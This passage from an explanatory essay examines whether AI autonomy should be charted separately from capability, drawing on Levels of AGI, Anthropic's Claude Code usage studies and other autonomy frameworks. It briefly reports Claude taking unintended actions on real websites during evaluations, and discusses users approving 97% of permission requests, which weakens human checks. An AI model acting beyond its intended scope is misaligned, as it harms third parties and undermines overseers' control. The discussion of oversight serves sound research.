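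Morris and colleagues don't rule out any level, though on their view full autonomy could be reckless for some tasks. They want designers and users to choose a level that suits the context, and they stress that "No AI" will often be best for education, enjoyment, assessment or safety. A driving examiner, for example, needs to see the learner drive without automation.

Evidence from the lower levels suggests that more autonomy doesn't always mean more risk. The chatbots in the persuasion and companionship experiments could only talk, yet they changed people's opinions and attachments. A more autonomous system, such as a filter that deletes abusive comments on its own, may do less harm than these chatbots.

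Mitchell and colleagues' argument is stronger at the top of the scale, where nobody can catch a serious mistake before it takes effect. Choosing a level by context also assumes that the agent will stay within the context people chose for it. During evaluations, Claude took some unintended actions on real websites, whose owners had no say in how much autonomy it had.

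## Why chart autonomy separately from capability, and does the argument hold?

Choosing an Autonomy Level to suit the context makes sense only if people really have a choice. If more capable models always got more autonomy, a model's AGI Level would predict its Autonomy Level, and the second scale would add little to the first. Morris and colleagues think the two can differ, and their argument has four steps:

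1. Risk depends on the interface, the task, the scenario and the user, as well as on what the model can do.
2. Greater capability makes new ways of working with AI possible, but it doesn't determine which of them people adopt. Designers and users settle that, with safety as one consideration among several.
3. The Autonomy Level is therefore a choice, and the best choice may be lower than the highest level the model could handle.
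4. Anyone judging the risk of a system needs to know both its AGI Level and its Autonomy Level.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Capability limits which autonomy levels work well, and people choose a level at or below that limit. How much the autonomy scale adds to the capability scale depends on how often people choose a level well below that limit.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes two systems that show how far capability and autonomy can diverge. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting protein structures, but people give such a program its problem, its training data and its measure of success. Adam, a robot that King helped build in the 2000s, studied only the genes of yeast, yet it chose experiments to decide between competing hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory equipment and used the results to reassess the hypotheses. Because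 these are different systems doing different jobs, the comparison doesn't show that people could run either one at several levels of autonomy.

### Four reasons to choose "No AI"

The clearest cases of people using less AI than they could are the four in which Morris and colleagues recommend none: education, enjoyment, assessment and safety. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, learners and people taking driving tests would still have to drive, and some people would still enjoy driving. A person might also need to take over if the sensors failed or the weather was extreme.

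The safety example, in which a person takes over driving in a blizzard, supports the argument less well than the others. A learner would still have to drive in order to learn, however good the car became. But the person in the blizzard would have no reason to take over if the car's sensors worked in one. People choose less autonomy there because the car has become less capable, so the level still depends on capability.

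Education, enjoyment and assessment are also special cases, since the point of each is for a person to do the task. Ana, the shop owner, just wants to keep track of her stock, so if she gives a capable model less autonomy than it could handle, it will be because she doesn't trust it yet or wants a say in the result.

### How much autonomy do people give a coding agent?

The best test of whether people hold back in this way is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users changed the setting. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and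 stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, when the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, even across model releases. If capability alone determined autonomy, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product also improved. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

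This is decent evidence for the second step of the argument, but turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, which makes it look less autonomous. Only the rare, very long turns grew, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, as the number of users doubled in about a month. All the data come from one company, and people mostly use Claude Code for software, where they can run tests to catch mistakes.

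The comparison between new and experienced users is also imperfect, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have been keener on automation from the start. Their later sessions may have used newer models too, so some of the difference could be due to capability rather than experience.

Data from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggest that the user affects how much an agent does on its own, even when the model is much the same. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated how much each user knew about the task. One prompt from a novice typically led to five actions by the agent, and one from an expert led to twelve. Among sessions with the same family of models, in the same month and on similar work, each step up the five-point scale of expertise went with 9% more actions. That comes to about 40% over the four steps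 from novice to expert, much less than the raw difference.

Neither study recorded Autonomy Levels. Much of this variation could fall within a single level, because the scale does not account for whether people approve each action.

Anthropic's February study also supports the first step, that risk depends on the task. Claude rated nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks on computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The scores are one model's judgements, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

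### One agent with five roles for its user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the stronger claim that developers can design an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. They define five levels by what the user does. To show that the agent itself need not change from level to level, they imagine one that can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

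| User's role | What happens to the request |
| --- | --- |
| Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for direction along the way. |
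| Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs something like a password or a decision on the report's format. |
| Observer | The agent writes the report alone. The user can read its activity log or switch it off. |

The names are easy to confuse with those in "Levels of AGI", where the AI is the consultant at Autonomy Level 2 and the user leads. Here the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

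A developer could build all five versions with the same model, which is more than Morris and colleagues show. But a weak model in the last version might write a very bad report. Autonomy is therefore independent of capability in what developers can build, while the "unlocking" predictions are about what people can use successfully. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that capability influences autonomy, and add that even a weak agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

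Their proposed test makes the autonomy level depend on capability after all. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it gets the highest level. Otherwise they repeat the tasks with more and more help until it reaches that rate, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. A more capable model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its developer had changed nothing about when it consults people.

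### Will competition make the choice?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise, partly because waiting for a person is slow and expensive. A company that approves every step may lose business to one that doesn't. In that case, people could choose a low level of autonomy but would rarely do so, and capability would predict autonomy fairly well.

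Claude Code has moved in the direction Branwen expected. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of the requests they did see. Feng, McDonald and Zhang had warned that approvers might stop paying attention, and the high approval rate suggests that many had. Although these users were nominally checking every action, the agent may have had nearly as much freedom as it would have had without permission requests.

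In August, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers so that an automated check reviews each action instead of asking the user to approve it. It reported that business customers who used this mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Some of that increase may be because keener users adopted the mode first, but competitors of those customers would still feel pressure to adopt it after seeing a figure like that.

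Users still rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They seem to have stopped checking individual steps but kept a say in the direction of the work.

Competition is also weaker where someone sets rules for everybody. A driving test can require every candidate to drive unaided, so no candidate loses out to a rival with a better car. In business, Morris and colleagues may be right that a lower level is often better, but wrong if they expect people to choose it. If users do move towards the highest level of autonomy that capability allows, that is a reason to keep recording autonomy separately, because a capability grade would not show the change.

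### Does autonomy belong in the definition of AGI?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI, as OpenAI's charter does. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. If he is right, a definition that leaves out autonomy might miss what makes AGI dangerous.

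Morris and colleagues can agree about the danger, since they also want people to judge risk from capability and autonomy together. They keep autonomy out of the definition of AGI because people can change a system's autonomy without changing the model. When Anthropic changed its default in August, many users' agents became more autonomous, but it would be odd to say that the same models had moved closer to AGI.

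Part of the disagreement comes from using "autonomy" to mean either that a system can work alone or that people let it. The ability to work alone is a capability like any other. Morris and colleagues want to chart the permission, but they don't fully separate the two. The metacognitive abilities that Autonomy Levels 3 to 5 may need are also a prerequisite for generality in their scheme, so the same abilities count towards a system's AGI Level.

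The two scales tend to rise together partly for this reason, and Morris and colleagues call them "correlated", but correlation alone doesn't make the second scale redundant. Doctors measure both height and weight, which are also correlated. An AI that knows when to ask for help can also do useful work at Autonomy Level 1, where it may never need to ask.

The overlap does weaken the third step of the argument, which treats the level as people's choice. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. So its autonomy in practice depended partly on the model's own behaviour. Anthropic describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", which seems more accurate than calling it a choice by designers and users.

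Weak capability can also leave people little choice about how much autonomy to give an AI. In *ZGCM-1*, the ZGCM Team (2026) used AI agents throughout the development of a small language model, then asked nine main contributors how autonomous the agents had been. They rated the agents as more autonomous in running experiments and monitoring than in designing the model's architecture, which depended more on human judgement. The researchers may have wanted to keep the design work for themselves, but it is at least as likely that the agents weren't good enough at it.

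### One scale or several?

A single scale also has to combine who starts the work, who makes the decisions and who checks the result. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. An Autonomy Level for a session with this split would have to ignore one of these figures or blend them.

Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, which seems to fit how experienced users worked with Claude Code. They approved more actions automatically and also interrupted more. But they had given up approving each action beforehand, which is another form of control. Longer turns also give users more time to interrupt, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

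*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts with four dimensions of authority but combines them into five levels. However, it lets the same AI have different levels for different tasks and contexts, so it doesn't treat autonomy as a fixed property of the system.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep their dimensions apart. They rate an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, with more weight for the physical world than for a simulation. Goal complexity covers things like whether it can break a goal into parts and balance them. The result is a profile:

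| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same on autonomy but differently on everything else. A regulator who knew only their autonomy ratings would treat a program confined to a board game like one that can operate a computer, so the full profile is clearly more informative. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction. Their scale therefore rates what a system is able to do alone, and would miss a developer's decision to make a capable agent ask before acting. *Defining AI Agents* makes a related criticism that most evaluations of autonomy, including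 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, rely on capability benchmarks.

Google DeepMind later used two axes to describe AI's part in mathematics. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) sort results by who contributed the mathematics: mainly people (H), people and AI together (C), or essentially AI alone (A). They separately grade each result's significance from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. A grade of 2 means a research journal could publish the result.

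How much of the work the AI did is a poor guide to how much a result matters. One A2 result concerns eigenweights, constants that arise in a branch of geometry. Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini models, calculated them correctly for three families of cases. The AI did all the mathematics, although people chose the questions and wrote the final paper. Other grade 2 papers fall under H and C, while the AI's solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős are only A0 or A1.

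However, significance differs somewhat from capability. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that many of the Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, so even a new solution could be easy. An "A" also doesn't mean that people had little to do. In December 2025, Aletheia worked on 700 of these problems and produced 212 possible solutions, which mathematicians had to sift through to find the 13 that correctly answered the question Erdős intended.
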